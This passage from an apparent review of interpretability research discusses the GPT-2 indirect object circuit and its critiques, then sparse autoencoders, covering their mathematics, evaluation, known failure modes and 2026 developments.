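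| Sentences | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The prediction was right. One of the researchers came up with the examples after thinking for about an hour, though the team conceded that someone could have found them without knowing the circuit.

An informal experiment posted in August 2026 got a much weaker effect. It repeated "Mary" inside a place name, so that John and Mary went to "Mary Park" in one version and somewhere like "Cedar Park" in the other. Over 128 matched pairs, the repeated name reduced the logit difference by 0.23 on average, and errors rose from 4.6% to 5.5%. The duplicate token heads responded to the second "Mary" about as strongly as they do to a repeated subject, but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John".

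In the paper's own adversarial sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". The two results are therefore compatible if the damage depends on whether these heads attend to the extra repeat. Nobody has shown that it does, since the 2026 experiment involved no patching, and Wang and colleagues said they did not understand the attention of the S-inhibition heads. Neither result fits the three-step procedure taken literally. With both names repeated, the procedure would discard both and have nothing left to output, yet the model still usually chose correctly.

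### Reviewers and a stricter test

One of an ICLR reviewer's two objections was that the submission defined the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", although the experiments measured only whether the model scored "Mary" higher than "John". Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) show how much this difference matters in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. When they required GPT-2 small to produce the right name, it succeeded on only 79.7% of 300 prompts. It failed 93.3% of the time when the object was "the keys", perhaps because "the keys to" is so often followed by "the".

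The reviewer also objected to the averaging in the faithfulness score. If the circuit's logit difference is too high on one sentence and too low on another, the errors cancel out. Averaging the absolute error on each sentence would prevent this, and by that measure the circuit is much less faithful.

The program chairs asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and for claims that the evidence could support. Wang and colleagues' abstract on the conference website still describes a task "that requires logical reasoning" and a circuit of 28 heads. The final paper reports 26 heads and no longer mentions logical reasoning, though it isn't clear that the reviewers prompted either change.

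A researcher who had helped the team answer the reviewers later wrote that the objections were correct and had improved the researcher's opinion of peer review. The researcher also thought the circuit was probably overfitted to its metric, and argued more generally that an explanation might recover over 90% of a large model's improvement over random guessing and still perform only as well as a model a hundredth of the size, in which case it would explain nothing that makes the large model special.

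Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the paper, tested the circuit more strictly with causal scrubbing, a method Redwood Research had developed partly in response to this work. The researcher states which paths through the network matter, then replaces the activations along all the other paths with those from a sentence with different names. If the researcher is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

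With the MLPs left alone, as in the paper, the circuit kept 50% of the logit difference. In a stricter version that allowed only direct connections between the heads inside the circuit, it kept 22%. Both figures are rough, because they come from 100 sentences and the results varied greatly between them. Part of the drop from 87% comes from the method. Activations from another sentence can mislead the model, while an average only removes information. Causal scrubbing also tests individual paths, whereas the faithfulness test lets every head in the circuit receive input from any other. Variengien concluded that the circuit was one of the best short descriptions of how the model does the task, but that many more paths mattered than anyone could describe succinctly.

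### A standard test case

Finding the circuit by hand took a great deal of work, and co-author Arthur Conmy later led a 2023 project on automated circuit discovery. The project's method scores each connection in a network by how much patching it changes the output, and keeps only those above a threshold. The indirect object task was an obvious place to try such methods because their results could be compared with the circuit already found by hand.

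But that answer depends on the choice of ablation. Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that seemingly minor changes to the ablation procedure can greatly alter a circuit's faithfulness score. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why this happens. If the replacement sentence swaps one name for a random one, the task becomes choosing "Mary" over a random name, which may involve different parts of the model.

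MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses indirect object identification as one of four tasks for comparing methods. It includes 40,000 sentences and keeps a private test set with names that don't appear in the public data. It also addresses an ambiguity in the original faithfulness criterion. Some researchers want a circuit to contain the parts of a network that help it do a task, while others want every part that affects its performance, including those that make it worse. The negative name movers belong only in the second kind of circuit.

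Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is the logit difference, *N* the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A circuit that leaves out harmful parts can score above 1. The benchmark therefore uses two measures, each calculated over circuits of many sizes. One rewards high values of *f*, and the other rewards values close to 1. The best methods either estimated each connection's effect (attribution) or learned which connections to keep (mask optimisation).

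By 2026 the circuit was so well known that language models had memorised it. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs and runs experiments to work out what each head does, and compared its conclusions with six published circuit analyses. Its results looked competitive with those of human experts. But when the researchers asked Claude about this circuit directly, it listed the heads by number, including all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads. Its list of duplicate token heads wrongly included one head that is not in the circuit and another that the original paper classes as a previous token head. GPT-5, which graded the agent's answers, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit.

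The agent seems to have relied at least partly on the experimental evidence and not only on memory, because its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced more than 70% of the experimental signal with scrambled results. At lower noise levels its accuracy hardly changed, either because it remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern. An agent's success at rediscovering this circuit is therefore poor evidence that it could analyse an unfamiliar one.

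## Sparse autoencoder features in language models

The circuit in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads. Heads are convenient units because the model's designers defined them, but a head may do more than one job, and individual neurons often do. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and can infer little about the text from knowing that one is active.

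The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

*f*₁ = (1, 0), *f*₂ = (−½, √3/2), *f*₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

If the two coordinates are neurons, the first one responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic. The direction of the activation still identifies the feature, as long as only one is active. If all three are active with equal strength, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, so that few are active at once. Many properties of text are sparse. For example, most passages contain neither Korean nor HTTP requests.

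All this assumes that features are directions. Bricken and colleagues cite Othello-GPT in support, because its apparently nonlinear board turned out to be linear.

### How the autoencoder works

Huben and colleagues, the team usually cited as Cunningham et al., looked for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It converts an activation *x* into a code *c*, a list with one entry per feature, and then rebuilds the activation from the code:

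*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c* = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rows of *M* are the feature directions *f*, each of length 1, and together they form the dictionary. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*‖*c*‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant *α* times the sum of the entries of *c*.

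The three directions in the plane show why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the activation is 2*f*₁. The code (2, 0, 0) reconstructs it exactly, but so does (2+*t*, *t*, *t*) for any *t* of zero or more, such as (3, 1, 1), because the three directions add up to zero. The entries sum to 2 + 3*t*, so the penalty is lowest at *t* = 0, where only the first feature is active.

The penalty also makes the active entry slightly too small, an effect called shrinkage. With *α* = 0.2 and only the first entry, *c*, active, the loss is (2 − *c*)² + 0.2*c*, which is lowest at *c* = 1.9 rather than 2. The encoder can produce this code exactly. *Mx* is (2, −1, −1), adding a bias of −0.1 to each entry gives (1.9, −1.1, −1.1), and ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, giving (1.9, 0, 0).

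Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from December 2022, tested whether a sparse autoencoder can find the right directions without being given them. The test used artificial data built from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions. To the researchers' slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered almost all of them, even with a dictionary several times too large. When the sparsity penalty was too weak, however, it reconstructed the data well from the wrong directions, so low reconstruction error does not prove that the features are right. Results on a small language model differed enough from those on artificial data that the team called for more experiments.

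### Scoring features automatically

Lee Sharkey worked on the interim report and co-authored the ICLR paper. The paper's experiments mainly used Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, and Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single GPU.

The dictionaries had thousands of entries, too many to read by hand. Huben and colleagues therefore used a scoring method from OpenAI:

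1. Run the model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and record how active the feature is at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the fragments where the feature is most active, and ask it to explain what the feature responds to.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation and ask it to predict the feature's activation at each token of ten other fragments, half of them chosen for high activation and half at random.
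4. Take the correlation between the predicted and actual activations as the feature's score.

Among the first five features in one dictionary, which are in arbitrary order, GPT-4 described one as the letter "W" and words beginning with it (score 0.55) and another as legal terms and court cases (0.19). It described a third as "actions performed by a subject or object", but that explanation scored −0.11, so it was useless.

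Huben and colleagues compared the interpretability of 150 SAE features with that of 150 directions from each of four alternatives: random directions, the residual stream's own coordinates, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the SAE features scored far higher than all four. Their advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE features' advantage was minimal in the last layer. The residual stream's coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. In the MLPs, many SAE features scored higher than the neurons, but many others never activated.

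The team ruled out two simple explanations for the advantage. Scoring on random fragments alone lowered every method's scores, but the SAE stayed ahead. Restricting PCA and ICA to as many active directions as the SAE used narrowed the gap only slightly. But dictionaries with fewer entries than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as large ones. High scores are therefore not evidence that the method has separated features in superposition, because a dictionary that small can't contain more features than dimensions.

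The score also depends on the explainer, so a clear feature gets a low score if GPT-4 describes it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that it is hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the feature. The method has become cheaper, though. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

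### Names, apostrophes and brackets

Huben and colleagues next tested whether the features affect what a model does, using the indirect object task from the previous section. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence about Alice and Bob, and on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They then edited the residual stream at layer 11 during the first sentence:

*x*′ = *x* + Σ (*c̄*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ)*f*ⱼ.

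Here *c* is the code for the original sentence, *c̄* is the code for the altered one, and the sum covers only the features chosen for patching. The team chose these features by ranking all of them with Arthur Conmy's circuit-discovery algorithm, using 50 examples. They then measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence.

Patching SAE features brought the model equally close to the target output with fewer patches and smaller edits than patching PCA directions. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity seems to be responsible. The sparsest dictionaries could not fully reach the target output because their reconstructions lose information. The experiment shows that SAE features separate the relevant information more cleanly than PCA does at one layer, but it doesn't show how the model determines which name to use.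 It also used a different model, so it neither confirms nor refutes the circuit of 26 heads.

In one case study, a feature is active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the logit for "s", the usual next token in words like "let's". Two other features respond to apostrophes in other contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't". Another feature, in the last layer of Pythia-70M, makes closing brackets more likely. The team removed features from earlier layers one at a time and traced it to features for text that comes before a closing bracket, such as dates and acronyms. These examples show that the method can find clear and causally relevant directions, but the team searched for them deliberately, so they aren't evidence about the typical feature.

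Huben and colleagues reported that their dictionaries missed some of the information in the activations. When they replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 25 equally likely tokens and choosing among 40. The MLPs were harder still. With two features per neuron, more than half of the dictionary could be too inactive to score. The team also found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no setting that stood out, and took this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition.

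Their long-term hope was "enumerative safety", an idea from Anthropic. If researchers could explain a model's computations using a complete list of its features, they could guarantee that it would not do dangerous things such as deceive people. A list that leaves perplexity at 40 is not complete, and a guarantee would be only as reliable as the explanations of the individual features.

### Larger dictionaries and larger models

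*Towards Monosemanticity* came out in October 2023, a few weeks after the preprint by Huben and colleagues, which it cites. Anthropic's team studied a smaller model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, but used 8 billion activation vectors, compared with at most 50 million in the ICLR paper. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features.

Adam Jermyn, a co-author, also rated the interpretability of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Bricken and colleagues also replaced the MLP's activations with the reconstruction from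 their main dictionary of 4,096 features, which kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to reducing the loss. The largest dictionary, trained with a weaker penalty, kept 94.5%.

In 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in a paper that Hoagy Cunningham co-authored. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and by strengthening it Anthropic made a chatbot that brought the bridge into every conversation. *EIS XIII*, an essay from May 2024, accused the company of overselling the work in the name of safety and of leaving out earlier research on interpretability illusions, where a unit seems to have a clear meaning only because of the examples chosen. The bridge feature clearly had the expected effect, but this is little evidence about the millions of other features.

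In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, Gao, Dupre la Tour and colleagues dropped the L1 penalty. Their autoencoder keeps the *k* largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. In the example with three directions, *k* = 1 gives (2, 0, 0), without shrinkage. They also changed the training so that few features were dead (never active), even in their largest dictionaries. Barez and colleagues put the share of dead features in a badly tuned SAE at 10–50%, but researchers have largely learned to manage this problem.

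### Features that change

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, which is a more basic difficulty. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes into ordinary text. They conjectured that a small dictionary summarises a larger set of true features. The third base64 feature supports this conjecture because it picked out a real distinction that nobody had been looking for.

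Other changes are harder to defend. Barez and colleagues describe absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S fails to respond to "short" because a more specific feature responds instead. The L1 penalty encourages this. If "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" are perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1, using both adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single direction halfway between them represents the same sum with one entry of √2, which adds only about 1.41. A safety monitor that relied on the general feature would miss the absorbed cases without any warning.

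Retraining an SAE from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features. Frequent, clear features tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot. Barez and colleagues recommend treating an SAE's features as one valid approximation among several. This is sensible, but it means abandoning the complete list of features that enumerative safety requires.

### Random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had automated interpretability scores and reconstruction measures similar to those of SAEs for the trained models.

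Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many features for single tokens, such as "span" or "file", and others that they couldn't make sense of, and concluded that training creates richer structure. The two findings are compatible, because even a random network gives each token its own vector. An SAE can therefore find features for single tokens, which are easy to explain and predict. A high average score may reflect the text more than anything the model has learned.

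Causal evidence is the better defence of SAEs. An SAE learns from activations at one point in the network and has no information about what later layers do with them, so a feature's sensible effect on the output can't be an artefact of the text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict which token each feature promotes, and then removed the feature. The predicted token's logit typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control features of the same strength. But by their criteria, only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models promote a coherent group of tokens, and the exact share depends on the cutoff they chose. Some of the other features may direct attention instead, which a description of the text around a feature wouldn't reveal.

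### Known and unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the most damaging results, which came from practical tests in 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on the model's activations, even when data were scarce or the labels unreliable. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found four simple methods that detected them better than an SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than strengthening an SAE feature for making a model mention a concept.

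The result for detection is unsurprising in hindsight, because an SAE's code is computed from the activations and loses some of their information, which a good probe on the activations can still use. Still, the negative results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to announce in 2025 that it would give SAE research lower priority.

Peng and colleagues reply that all these tests start from a concept the researcher has already chosen. For example, training a probe for basketball players requires examples of them. An SAE needs no labels, so researchers can use it to find concepts that nobody thought to test. They have used SAEs to find out which properties of a headline predict how many readers click on it, and which concepts a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Peng and colleagues also point to newer work in which SAEs are more competitive on known concepts.

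This is a good argument for using SAEs to generate hypotheses that researchers can test in other ways. It is less useful to someone who wants to show that a model does not represent something dangerous, because the absence of a feature proves very little if half the dictionary changes with the random seed.

### Board games as an answer key

Researchers can use board-game models to check what an SAE misses, because they know which features to expect. In 2024 Robert Huben trained SAEs on Othello-GPT, looked for features that matched 180 facts about the board state, and found nine. Linear probes can read almost the whole board from the same network, so the SAEs missed most of the board information that the network represents linearly.

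Adam Karvonen and colleagues followed with a larger set of SAEs for chess and Othello models. These SAEs recovered much more of the board and did better on trained networks than on random ones, which answers part of the objection from random networks. They still did worse than linear probes.

Othello may be an unfair test of SAEs, which assume that few features are active at a time. Every square is always in some state, so dozens of facts about the board are true at once. But nobody knows how much of what a language model represents is sparse. The board games show that an SAE can miss features that the network certainly has, and in a language model researchers would have no list of true features to check for such omissions.

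### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

SAEs are still widely used, and researchers have published ready-made dictionaries for several open models. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set for its Gemma 3 models, in the same year it deprioritized SAE research. Dictionaries now contain millions of features, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) argue in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* that the bottleneck has moved from learning features to finding the useful ones. They built a browser that groups features with similar explanations.

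In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. The others were noisier than the field had assumed, so some reported improvements between SAE designs may be due to chance.

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computed them. One successor, the transcoder, learns to predict an MLP's output from its input through a sparse code, so it approximates the MLP's computation. Anthropic used a transcoder that spans several layers to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. Another successor, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary for several layers or for two models. With two models, researchers can look for features that one has and the other lacks.

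Auditors also use SAEs to investigate odd behaviour in new models. In 2026 Anthropic introduced an alternative, J-Lens, which estimates which words a model would become more likely to say, now or later, if a given part of its activations were slightly stronger. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which the company commissioned from an outside researcher, predicts that J-Lens could become a standard auditing tool, comparable to SAEs and easier to make. It needs only a few short prompts to set up, and it favours concepts that the model can put into words, whereas an SAE's features need further filtering. The reviewer expects J-Lens to suggest hypotheses but also to miss important things and raise false alarms, and says that almost no existing interpretability technique can reliably flag everything that matters.
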